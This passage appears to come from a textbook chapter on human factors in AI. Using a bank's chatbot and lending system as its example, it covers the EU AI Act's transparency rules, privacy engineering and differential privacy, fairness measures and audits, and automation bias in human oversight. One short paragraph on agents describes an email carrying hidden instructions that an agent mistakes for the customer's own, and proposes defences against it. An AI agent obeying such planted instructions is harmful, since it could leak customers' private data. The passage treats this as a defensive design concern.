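All four duties have exceptions for law enforcement, and deepfakes that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

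Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough notice, nor is calling a chatbot an "assistant" or stating that "this system uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. In riskier contexts, such as financial advice and complaints handling, the Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary. It also warns of "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop reading them. The guidelines don't specify how many reminders are too many or what share of users must understand the notice, so the bank still needs to set its own acceptance criterion and test the notice against it.

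Article 50 does little for someone refused a loan. The duty that covers chatbots does not apply to software that only gives a score to a loan officer, because that software does not interact with the applicant. Other rules matter more here. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use, and State and colleagues note that the Act includes a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk systems. Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision with serious effects, the applicant can generally demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Lawyers disagree about whether the GDPR also creates a right to an explanation, because it mentions one only in its introductory recitals.

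### Who carries the burden

Disclosure can shift work and blame to the user. Felzmann and colleagues draw this objection from research on privacy policies, which people mostly ignore because the text means nothing to them. A bank that has warned customers about its chatbot's mistakes might blame a customer who believed a wrong answer about interest rates. Information is also of little use to people without alternatives. If every lender in the area uses the same score, an applicant who understands it perfectly has no more choice than before.

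The objection is a strong argument against using disclosure in place of other protections, but a weaker one for disclosing less, because a refused applicant would still be refused and would have less information to contest the decision. People better able to carry the burden can also take it on. The bank can correct known faults before resorting to warnings, and auditors and regulators can examine error rates that applicants lack the time or training to check. Applicants then need only the few facts they can act on and a person to call.

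For each notice, the team can ask what would happen if nobody read it. If customers who miss the warning about the chatbot could end up with a loan they can't afford, the bank should have a person check the terms with them before they sign.

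## Privacy: engineering protections that people understand

A customer who asks a bank's chatbot about a loan may mention an illness. Telling the bank may be reasonable, but the customer would object if the bank told their employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum based her theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on this difference. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the context in which people shared it. To describe a flow, a team has to say who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence. A change in any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

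A team therefore can't judge a flow from the data alone and has to study what people expect. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, asked 1,216 people in the United States to imagine sharing their salary or medical records with a research or transparency project, and then asked which possible disclosures they would want to understand first. The answers varied with the recipient, even though the data were the same. About 60 percent chose disclosure to other organisations, 52 percent to hackers, 41 percent in published charts and 40 percent to the police.

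Expectations can also be too low. Someone who assumes that every company sells its customers' data may not think this is right, so a team should ask what people think should happen to their data as well as what they expect to happen.

### From a data map to a tested control

Engineers start by mapping where the data goes. A chat might go from a customer's phone to the bank, to the supplier of the language model, into a log, and then to staff who check quality. Many customers probably don't imagine that their chats are logged and read by staff.

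For each flow, the team lists what could go wrong. LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, is named after the initials of seven kinds of threat.

| Threat | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Linking | The bank connects an anonymous chat about debt with a later loan application |
| Identifying | A job and a village reveal who wrote an unnamed chat |
| Non-repudiation | A customer can't plausibly deny having asked about bankruptcy |
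| Detecting | An outsider sees that someone uses the debt-advice service, without reading a word |
| Data disclosure | The supplier gets the customer's whole file when it needs only the question |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Customers don't know that staff read chats and can't delete them |
| Non-compliance | The bank keeps chats for longer than the law allows |

Non-repudiation is an odd item, because security engineers usually want it. The bank needs proof that a customer accepted a loan, but not that they once asked about bankruptcy, so the team has to decide for each record whether proof is needed.

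The most reliable remedy is to collect less data. The chatbot can explain interest rates without identifying the user. The bank can then encrypt the data it needs, limit who may read it and set a date for deleting it.

Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't Look at the Data!* that removing names or publishing only totals is not enough to protect privacy. Suppose a company reports that 12 of its employees are in debt, then reports 11 after one person leaves. Anyone who knows who left, and that nothing else changed, can work out that this person was in debt.

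Finally, the team tests the controls with users. It could ask customers to delete a chat and then say who can still read it. A "delete" button that leaves a copy in the supplier's log might do well in a test of whether people can find the button, but would fail this one.

### Randomised response and differential privacy

Differential privacy reduces what totals can reveal about individuals by adding random noise, which limits how much any result can depend on one person's data. The simplest example is randomised response, a survey technique.

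Suppose the bank wants to know how many customers have missed a payment to another lender. Each customer tosses a coin in private. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. Someone who has missed a payment says "yes" with probability ½ + ¼ = 0.75, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 0.25. A "yes" therefore makes a missed payment more likely but doesn't prove it.

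In general, a procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

In the survey, the largest ratio between the two probabilities is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so epsilon (ε) is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger protection. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a person's participation changes the odds of a correct guess about them by a factor of at most *e*^ε. If a bank employee thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a customer has missed a payment, the odds are 1 to 9. A "yes" answer raises the odds to 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance.

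The bank can still estimate the true rate. If a share *p* of customers have missed a payment, the expected share of "yes" answers is

*q* = 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*, so *p* = 2*q* − 0.5.

If 350 of 1,000 customers say "yes", the estimate is 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 20 percent. Its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if everyone had answered directly and truthfully, and the bank would need almost six times as many customers to make up the difference. With 50 customers, the margin would be about 26 points. Asking the same question again with new coin tosses weakens the protection, because two answers can multiply the odds by nine. Organisations therefore set a total "privacy budget" across all the questions they ask of the data.

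Randomised response belongs to the local model of differential privacy, which adds noise to people's answers before anyone collects them. In the central model, an organisation collects the exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, note that Google and Apple have used the local model for browser data, while the US Census Bureau used the central one. Without other safeguards, a hacker, an employee or a court order might still expose the exact data held under the central model. A customer therefore can't tell from the words "differentially private" whether the bank's staff can read their answer.

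### What people think the guarantee means

Most descriptions that people encounter leave this out. Cummings and colleagues collected 76 descriptions from companies, the media and academic work, and condensed them into six. They showed 1,208 people either one of the six or no description. People who read that they would incur "almost no risk" had 2.6 times the odds of expecting protection from hackers as people who saw no description, though that expectation is wrong in the central model. None of the six descriptions significantly changed how many people were willing to share their data.

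Smart and colleagues instead tried a label like the nutrition label on food. It lists who might see the data, such as hackers, employees and the police, and what each could see with and without the protection. They tested the label, alone and combined with other explanations, on 698 people. People who saw the label answered about one more of five questions correctly than those who read an earlier explanation. Describing how the noise works, or comparing it to a disguise, did not significantly help.

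The label had an advantage because it contained the answers to the test. Smart and colleagues fairly reply that these are the facts people need, but people may read a label less carefully on a real sign-up screen than in a paid survey. Showing the disguise comparison and the description of the noise together made people feel that they understood better but didn't improve their answers, so a team shouldn't just ask users whether they understand.

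Colours also confused people in early interviews. Some took red to mean danger, while others took it to mean almost the opposite, that the label's designers had stopped the flow of data.

The label presents protection as all or nothing, although its strength depends on ε. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) translated ε into odds. They asked 963 people to imagine an employee taking a workplace survey about whether their manager supports them. The employee wants to answer "no", and the manager knows that all the employee's colleagues will answer "yes". The manager then receives a noisy count of the "no" answers.

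| ε | Reports out of 100 that point to a "no" if the employee stays out | If the employee answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Answering honestly hardly changes what the manager will believe when ε is 0.1, but it almost reveals the employee's answer when ε is 4. People who saw such odds understood the risk much better than people who saw five sample reports. Their odds of sharing their answer were also roughly twice those of people who read a standard description without ε, though willingness to share fell as ε rose.

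However, people who saw the sample reports were the most willing to share their data, even though this was the format people understood worst. A higher rate of sharing is therefore not evidence of a better explanation. An accurate explanation of a weak protection should lead some people not to share.

Better descriptions can improve understanding, but their effect on sharing is inconsistent. Nanayakkara and colleagues may have found an effect because their odds compared the two choices people had, whereas the other descriptions covered the system in general. In all these experiments, people made hypothetical decisions without sharing real medical records or risking retaliation from a manager.

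### When practitioners misread the settings

The people who run these systems can misunderstand them as well. Sarathy and colleagues watched 19 researchers and data archivists, all new to differential privacy, use a prototype tool to analyse or release statistics. Most understood that allocating more of the privacy budget to one statistic makes it more accurate and leaves less for the others, but the tool's remaining settings confused them.

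To add the right amount of noise to an average income, for example, the software needs a range of possible incomes, which the analyst must choose without looking at the data. A wider range adds more noise but leaves ε, and therefore the privacy guarantee, unchanged. One participant entered a wide range for income because they thought it would hide a sensitive variable better, but it only made the result less accurate. Another set an upper limit far too high and got a chart they couldn't interpret, a mistake that would have used up part of the privacy budget on real data.

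Only a few participants confused ranges with privacy settings, and all of them were beginners using an unfinished tool, so the study doesn't show that such mistakes are common among experienced users. It does suggest that a bank shouldn't let its analysts control these settings without training. Several participants said the same, and some feared being liable for a leak.

### Consent screens

A bank that judges its consent screen by how many people press "accept" makes the same mistake as one that judges an explanation by how many people share. Designers can easily increase acceptances by making "accept" a bright button and hiding "refuse" two screens away, ticking the box in advance, or asking again at every visit until the customer gives in. These manipulative designs, often called dark patterns, lead people into errors on purpose, whereas the B-17's cockpit did so by accident.

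Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. For the bank's chatbot, this means asking for consent when the bank needs the data, making the accept and refuse buttons equally prominent, and saying plainly what happens if the person refuses. The bank can test the consent screen by swapping the buttons for some volunteers. If many more people accept in one version, their answers reflect the layout rather than their wishes. The bank can also ask those who accepted what they think they agreed to, then explain the actual terms and ask whether they would decide differently.

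Well-designed consent buttons can't make a choice free if the person fears the consequences of refusing. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) reports that some scholars doubt job seekers can give valid consent at all, because employers have so much power over them. A loan applicant may be in a similar position. If so, the bank does better to leave out data it doesn't need than to ask permission for it.

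### Chatbots and agents

People tell chatbots things that they say they want to keep private. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a study by Liu and colleagues of people in China who consult language models about their health. Many disclosed personal information despite strong concerns, because doing so was convenient and because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the information would stay confidential. Participants considered disclosure much less acceptable if the data would be stored or shared.

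Contextual integrity offers an explanation for this other than hypocrisy. The conversation resembles a visit to the doctor, so people may apply the norms of a doctor's office to a company that hasn't promised to follow them. A notice about storage should therefore appear before people describe their first symptom, rather than in the terms and conditions.

A model can also infer things that people never typed. A customer who complains about the night shift and asks about parking near a hospital has probably revealed their profession. Researchers have begun to test whether users can foresee this. *Beyond PII* (2025) asked people in the United States to estimate which of eight private attributes a model could infer from innocuous text, and to rewrite the text to prevent it. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) put an app on people's own phones, showed them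 what a language model inferred from their data, and asked whether the inferences were right and whether they would reconsider giving apps access. The bank could copy the second method, because customers can judge a concrete inference about themselves more easily than a warning that "AI may analyse your data".

Agents with access to email and other accounts increase privacy risks because they can send information as well as receive it. Suppose a customer asks an agent to complete a loan application. The agent needs three payslips, but it can open the whole mailbox, including a letter from a clinic. It might attach the letter because the contents seem relevant to the customer's income. A stranger could also send an email with hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for the customer's own.

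Limiting the agent to one folder for a set time would prevent much of this. The agent could also show the customer the recipient and the exact attachments before it sends anything. But if it asks about every message, people will probably start approving without reading, so it seems better to ask only when information is about to reach someone new. A team can test both protections by planting an invented clinic letter in a test mailbox, then counting how often the agent tries to send it and how many users notice it on the confirmation screen.

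### Testing for unfairness without exposing people

Collecting less data makes it harder to test a lending system for unfairness, because the test needs data such as applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR prohibits processing such data, with some exceptions.

Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 widened the exception for bias testing, according to the privacy association IAPP. Under the new Article 4a, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must limit re-use, apply state-of-the-art security and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a extends this permission to other AI systems and to deployers. In January, the EU's data protection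 authorities had asked lawmakers to keep such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported.

Multi-party computation is a technical safeguard that lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. He and colleagues describe a version for hiring that would also suit lending. After the decision, an applicant may give their ethnicity to a trusted third party, which uses a random number to split the code for their group into two shares. If the code is 1 and the random number is 57, the third party keeps 1 + 57 = 58 and the company gets 1 − 57 = −56. Half the sum of the shares is 1, but neither share reveals the code on its own. Software then combines the shares in encrypted form and reports only the approval rate for each group. The third party must also delete the random number, or it could work out the code from its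 own share.

This adds no noise to the result, which matters for small groups. He and colleagues cite Zaccour and colleagues, who found that fairness measures under differential privacy stay reliable with about 1,000 people when ε is around 0.5, but only with more than 5,000 when ε is around 0.05.

Such methods work only if people share their data. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe. When people ranked the features of a data-sharing scheme, they put privacy risks first, such as the type of data and how the scheme protects it. When they chose between complete schemes, the fairness goal and the payment mattered more. Surprisingly, people were more willing to take part when a scheme asked for more data, perhaps because they thought it would contribute more to fairness. They also trusted research centres more than companies. The choices were again hypothetical, for gift cards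 of up to $5.

Encryption also can't correct for differences in who volunteers their ethnicity. Suppose the bank approves 60 percent of majority applicants and 40 percent of minority applicants. If approved minority applicants are twice as likely as refused ones to state their ethnicity, the minority's approval rate will appear to be 57 percent. If majority applicants answer equally often whatever the decision, the apparent gap will be three points instead of the true 20. Because the bank knows every applicant's decision, it can compare the approval rates of those who answered and those who didn't. If the rate is higher among those who answered, the bank should distrust the result.

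The conflict between privacy and fairness is smaller if the bank considers who receives information and for what purpose. An applicant may reasonably object to a loan officer seeing their ethnicity but accept an independent auditor using it to check for discrimination. The bank can ask for applicants' ethnicity after the lending decision, keep the answer away from the lending system and its staff, and show applicants a label listing who can see it.

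## Fairness: choosing a measure and testing it with people

Once the bank knows applicants' ethnicity, it still has to decide what to compare between the groups. According to *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), experts have proposed 109 fairness measures, and more than 20 are widely used. Comparing a few of them shows why a system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

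### Three measures, one example

Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 50 people are qualified, meaning they would repay the loan, compared with 20 in group B. In each group, a tool accepts 80 percent of the qualified applicants and 10 percent of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted (*a*) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified but refused (*b*) | 10 | 4 |
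| Unqualified but accepted (*c*) | 5 | 8 |
| Unqualified and refused (*d*) | 45 | 72 |

Each measure requires certain rates to be the same in both groups.

| Measure | Technical name | Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Demographic parity | (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) | 45% | 24% |
| Equal error rates | Equalised odds | Wrongly refused: *b* / (*a* + *b*) | 20% | 20% |
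| | | Wrongly accepted: *c* / (*c* + *d*) | 10% | 10% |
| Equal precision | Predictive parity | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 89% | 67% |

The tool has equal error rates but fails the other two tests. A qualified applicant has the same chance of a loan in either group, yet group B gets about half as many loans, and a third of its borrowers can't repay, compared with a ninth in group A.

Closing one gap between the groups opens another. To reach 89 percent precision in group B while still accepting 16 qualified people, the tool could accept only two of the 80 unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant would then have a 2.5 percent chance of being accepted in group B, compared with 10 percent in group A. To equalise selection rates, the bank could either accept 45 people from group B, at least 25 of them unqualified, or accept only 24 from group A and turn away at least 26 qualified people.

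### The impossibility result

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), *m* the share of qualified people the tool refuses, *f* the share of unqualified people it accepts, and *v* its precision. Of the whole group, a share *p*(1 − *m*) is qualified and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is unqualified and accepted. The ratio of the second share to the first must equal (1 − *v*)/*v*, so

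*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*).

For group B, this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they can't also have the same *f* and the same *m*, except in special cases such as a tool that never accepts an unqualified person.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally precise for both groups, and both were right. Among the 6,150 defendants in the data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

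Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- Among people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent turn out to be positive cases, in each group separately.
- People who turn out to be positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
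- People who turn out to be negative cases also have the same average score in both groups.

A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. This also holds for human judgement, so replacing the tool with loan officers wouldn't avoid the problem.

Few teams need exact equality, however. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, used algebra and experiments on five real datasets to show that many models can come close to equality on both error rates and precision at once, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 datasets with similar results. Before trying to build such a model, a bank can work out whether one is possible from the base rates and the gap it will tolerate.

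A tool could accept the same 40 qualified people from group A and 16 from group B, but only three unqualified people from A and two from B. Precision would then be 93 and 89 percent, and the rates of wrongful acceptance 6 and 2.5 percent, so both gaps would be under five points. But this tool would wrongly accept five people instead of 13, and the bank may not have the data to build one that accurate. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which allows approximate fairness only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The gap in selection rates would also be relatively wider, with 43 people accepted from group A and 18 from group B.

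### Choosing is a value judgement

The bank therefore has to decide which gap is worst. Equal error rates keep qualified applicants in one group from being refused more often than those in the other. Equal precision matters to the bank, which loses money on bad loans, and to borrowers whom a bad loan could ruin. The case for equal selection rates is strongest if the difference in base rates results from past injustice, or if the bank has reason to doubt its figures. The bank may well have reason to doubt them, because it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. If its officers used to refuse good applicants from group B, the data will not show how many would have repaid.

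The right measure also depends on what happens to people after the decision. Chouldechova points out that a high-risk score can lead to a harsher penalty in one court system and to extra support in another. A false alarm harms the defendant in the first case but may help in the second. Bell and colleagues suggest that a school using predictions to offer tutoring look at the struggling students the tool misses.

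Teams often borrow a threshold instead of choosing one. Luo and colleagues mention a US legal benchmark that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the other's. The original tool would fail, because its ratio is 24 to 45, or 53 percent. A tool that met the benchmark could still refuse far more of the qualified people in one group than in the other.

### Asking the people a system judges

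Human factors methods can show what affected people think is at stake, though they can't prove that a fairness measure is right. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed people who were examining a system's data and predictions on screen. Some preferred equal error rates and others equal selection rates.

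Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, added a way to handle such disagreements. They recruited 18 people without knowledge of AI who could be subject to a credit rating system, and used an interactive tool to explain eight fairness measures to them. Each person ranked their three favourite measures, said how large a gap they would accept, and gave reasons. The participants then met in teams to negotiate a shared choice.

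The measures in the example with groups A and B are all group measures. The interactive tool also covered subgroup and individual measures. Subgroup measures cover combinations such as black women, whom a system may treat badly even if its results for women and for black people look fine separately. Individual measures require that similar people get similar results, or that a person's result stay the same if only their sex or ethnicity changes. But someone has to define "similar", and people will disagree about whether two applicants with the same income are similar if one has a gap in employment after having a child.

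For the 2025 study, Luo and colleagues asked 26 people to do the whole job that an AI expert normally does. The participants chose which features in a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants to check for unfairness, ranked them, matched each to a measure and set a threshold, thinking aloud throughout. Their choices went well beyond age and gender, the legally protected features in this dataset. They often used different measures for different features, and their thresholds were stricter than those experts commonly use. Some wanted to design their own measure.

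Engineers commonly apply one standard measure to sex and ethnicity, which would miss most of this. But the studies were small, and nobody's loan depended on the answers. Participants gave up nothing by choosing strict thresholds, whereas a bank that adopts them may have to accept a less accurate model or refuse more people. The reasons people give are therefore more useful than the thresholds they choose. The bank could show refused applicants the counts for groups A and B, without formulas, and ask which mistakes seem worst and why.

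People will still disagree. The bank can let them vote, as WeBuildAI did, or negotiate. Negotiation lets people change their minds for good reasons, but confident speakers may wear the others down. The bank should record each person's preference as well as the agreed one.

### Checklists that start a discussion

A checklist can make sure that a team discusses these choices. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 practitioners about how they worked, drafted the checklist, and revised it after two rounds of workshops. Workshop participants put notes on items they wanted to change and used coloured dots to mark items that would be easy or hard to carry out. In the second round, they also commented on storyboards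 of a team using the checklist.

The draft followed a system from the first idea to operation after launch, with six to 14 items at each of six stages. Practitioners wanted the items to come up when work already pauses. The final version includes the instruction to "define fairness criteria" but no criteria or thresholds, partly because participants feared that teams would game any number they had to meet. Another instruction is to seek the views of affected groups at every stage, which most participants thought would be difficult.

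Madaio and colleagues cite aviation as a warning about checklists. In the 1980s, several airliners crashed after crews misused them. Manufacturers had written many of the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items that seemed redundant or ran several together. A fairness checklist is also harder to follow than a pilot's, because a pilot can see whether the flaps are down, but there is no comparable way to check an item such as "scrutinise the data for potential fairness issues". Madaio and colleagues therefore prefer structural engineering as a model, where a checklist can confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks.

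Some practitioners worried that a checklist would still turn fairness into a box to tick. Madaio and colleagues did not test whether teams that use their checklist build fairer systems. Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how practitioners adapt a general checklist to their own product (*Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*), which is the step the airlines left out.

### How practitioners misuse fairness software

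Free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 calculate fairness measures and offer methods for reducing gaps between groups. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), 11 practitioners who had never used a fairness toolkit built a model to predict which students needed tutoring, then thought aloud while they tried both toolkits.

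Nine of them considered sex a sensitive feature, and seven of the nine tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered that other features might stand in for them. A bank that deletes applicants' sex may keep their occupation and working hours, from which a model can often reconstruct it. Without the sensitive data, the team also cannot measure the gap.

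Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to think through what the choice of measure or sensitive feature would imply. Five of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, changed their task to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits supported it better. Participants had little time, but several said they would work the same way in their jobs.

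For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked on predictions about hospital patients. Twelve ran every available measure without considering what each meant, and accepted a model if certain measures, often picked arbitrarily, reached a given value. A team that works this way can easily pick a flattering result, even by accident. For example, it could run every measure on groups A and B, truthfully report that the tool has equal error rates, and leave out the other results.

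The toolkits also did some good. Ten of the 30 participants had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness and started to discuss unfair outputs only after a tutorial on a toolkit. But Balayn and colleagues found no sign that the toolkits made anyone think more or less about other harms, or about whether a hospital should use the prediction at all. All ten participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other fields chose measures to suit the case, but half of those who had learned mainly from code did not. More curious people may be more likely to seek out such discussions, so the difference doesn't prove that the discussions help, but it is a good reason to have someone other than the engineer question the choice of measure.

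Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that few practitioners knew these toolkits before 2022, but that many have used them in their daily work and adapted them since 2023. According to their review, *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) found that fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, especially where employers support it. But misuse has continued, and practitioners in studies as recent as 2025 still confused basic measures. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments, so there is little evidence on whether any tool leads to fairer systems. The clearest change may be that people without technical training can now use some of these tools. The one in *EARN Fairness* lets them explore measures that earlier toolkits offered only to programmers.

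### Audits led by users

Even a well-chosen measure only detects gaps between groups that the team thought to compare, but users may notice others. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues had 17 people without technical training audit a model that flags toxic comments. Each person labelled a small number of comments, because labelling thousands would have taken far too long, and software predicted how they would judge the rest. The software then showed them where they probably disagreed with the model, and they investigated and wrote a report.

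The participants found problems that experts had already documented, as well as some that had received little attention. For example, the model missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed. The predicted labels can be wrong, so an auditor has to check the actual comments before relying on the labels. The model is also not always wrong when someone disagrees with it.

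This approach suits systems whose output people can see and judge. It works less well for lending, because an applicant sees one decision and can't compare it with anyone else's. The bank would have to give user auditors a set of invented applications and let them change details to see whether the decision changes.

According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, companies have increasingly involved users in audits since 2023, but mostly through intermediaries such as user researchers and after the main features are final. At that stage, users can report that a model treats them unfairly but have little influence over what it was built to do.

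### Fair advice, unfair decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues note that a score is often only one input to someone else's decision. Suppose the bank's loan officers review everyone the tool refuses. They approve five of the ten qualified people it wrongly refused in group A, but none of the four in group B. The tool's error rates are still equal, but qualified people now have a 90 percent chance of a loan in group A and an 80 percent chance in group B.

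Experiments suggest that people use algorithmic advice unevenly. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked crowdworkers to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Seeing the score led participants to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Even with the score, participants predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone.

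The experiment tested crowdworkers rather than judges, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. But Alex Albright found a related pattern in real bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode a recommendation of leniency more often for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white ones. Those judges may have had information that the records lacked, a possibility that the experiment's design rules out for the crowdworkers.

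The bank should therefore measure the fairness of final decisions as well as of the tool's advice. If it records the advice, the officer's decision and the applicant's group, it can compare how often officers overrule the tool for each group. To test whether ethnicity itself causes any difference, it can give officers invented applications with identical details and scores but different names.

### Generative systems

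All these measures assume that someone can say whether a decision was right, but a chatbot's answer is rarely right or wrong in that sense. In the 2026 review, Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define a fair output for generative AI, because a model can produce an enormous range of outputs and it is often unclear which groups those outputs affect.

Some tasks still have a clear result, such as whether an agent returned the right order, so researchers could measure how much less often an agent succeeded with speakers of African American Vernacular English. For open-ended answers, a team has to look for patterns across many outputs. The bank could run 1,000 chats that are identical except for the customer's name, half with typical men's names and half with women's. If 30 percent of the chats with men's names and 20 percent of those with women's names include a suggestion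 to invest, the gap is too large to attribute to chance, even though no single answer contains an error.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues argue that models should sometimes treat groups differently. For instance, a model should reflect that US law requires only men to register for the draft. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that existing methods of reducing bias can backfire by making a model ignore differences that matter. If a bank trained its chatbot to give everyone the same answer, the chatbot might not tell a customer about to go on maternity leave how a lower income would affect her repayments.

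So a count can show a difference, but not whether it is acceptable. The bank could remove the names from pairs of answers, show them to customers from the groups concerned, and ask which answer they would rather have received and whether the difference could cost someone money. If they consistently prefer the answers that went to men, the bank has found a problem that it could not have defined in advance with any of the three measures.

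## Human oversight that a person can carry out

Human oversight means that a person can understand and supervise an AI system and, where needed, stop or overrule it. The bank's loan officers exercise it when they review the lending system's refusals. The bank can easily write this duty into a job description, but to carry it out, officers need relevant information, an understanding of the system, time, authority, and a reason to stay alert.

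### What an overseer needs

An officer who sees only the data the system used is unlikely to notice what the system missed. Phoning the applicant about an odd payslip may give the officer new information. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to verify independently.

Understanding a system includes knowing roughly how often it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

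The time available to check each recommendation depends on workload. A bank officer with 40 applications in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the bank introduces the system to save money and raises the number to 160, the officer has three minutes, which may be enough to read a recommendation but not to check it. Officers' authority to overrule the system can also be merely formal. If they must justify every disagreement in writing but can agree with one click, the bank is discouraging them from using that authority.

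Staying alert is difficult even for motivated people. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Reviewing a good AI system's decisions is similar. If the system is wrong once in 100 applications, an officer who reviews 40 a day encounters an error every two or three days.

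Long runs of correct output also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. An officer might refuse a good applicant because the system recommended refusal, or overlook a forged payslip because the system raised no alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, attributes this mainly to how people allocate their attention. That may be why, as Green notes, automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

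The effect can be large among experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. A real product would probably be wrong less often, so radiologists would have fewer errors to miss, but they would also have less reason to check the suggestions.

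### When review adds errors

Suppose the lending system is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applications. An officer reviews them all, corrects 30 percent of the errors (15) and wrongly overrules 2 percent of the 950 correct recommendations (19). That leaves 35 of the original errors and adds 19 new ones, so the bank has paid for a review that raised the total from 50 to 54.

| Errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
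|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 30% | 2% | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 38% | 2% | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| 50% | 2% | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 30% | 1% | 35 | 9.5 | 44.5 |

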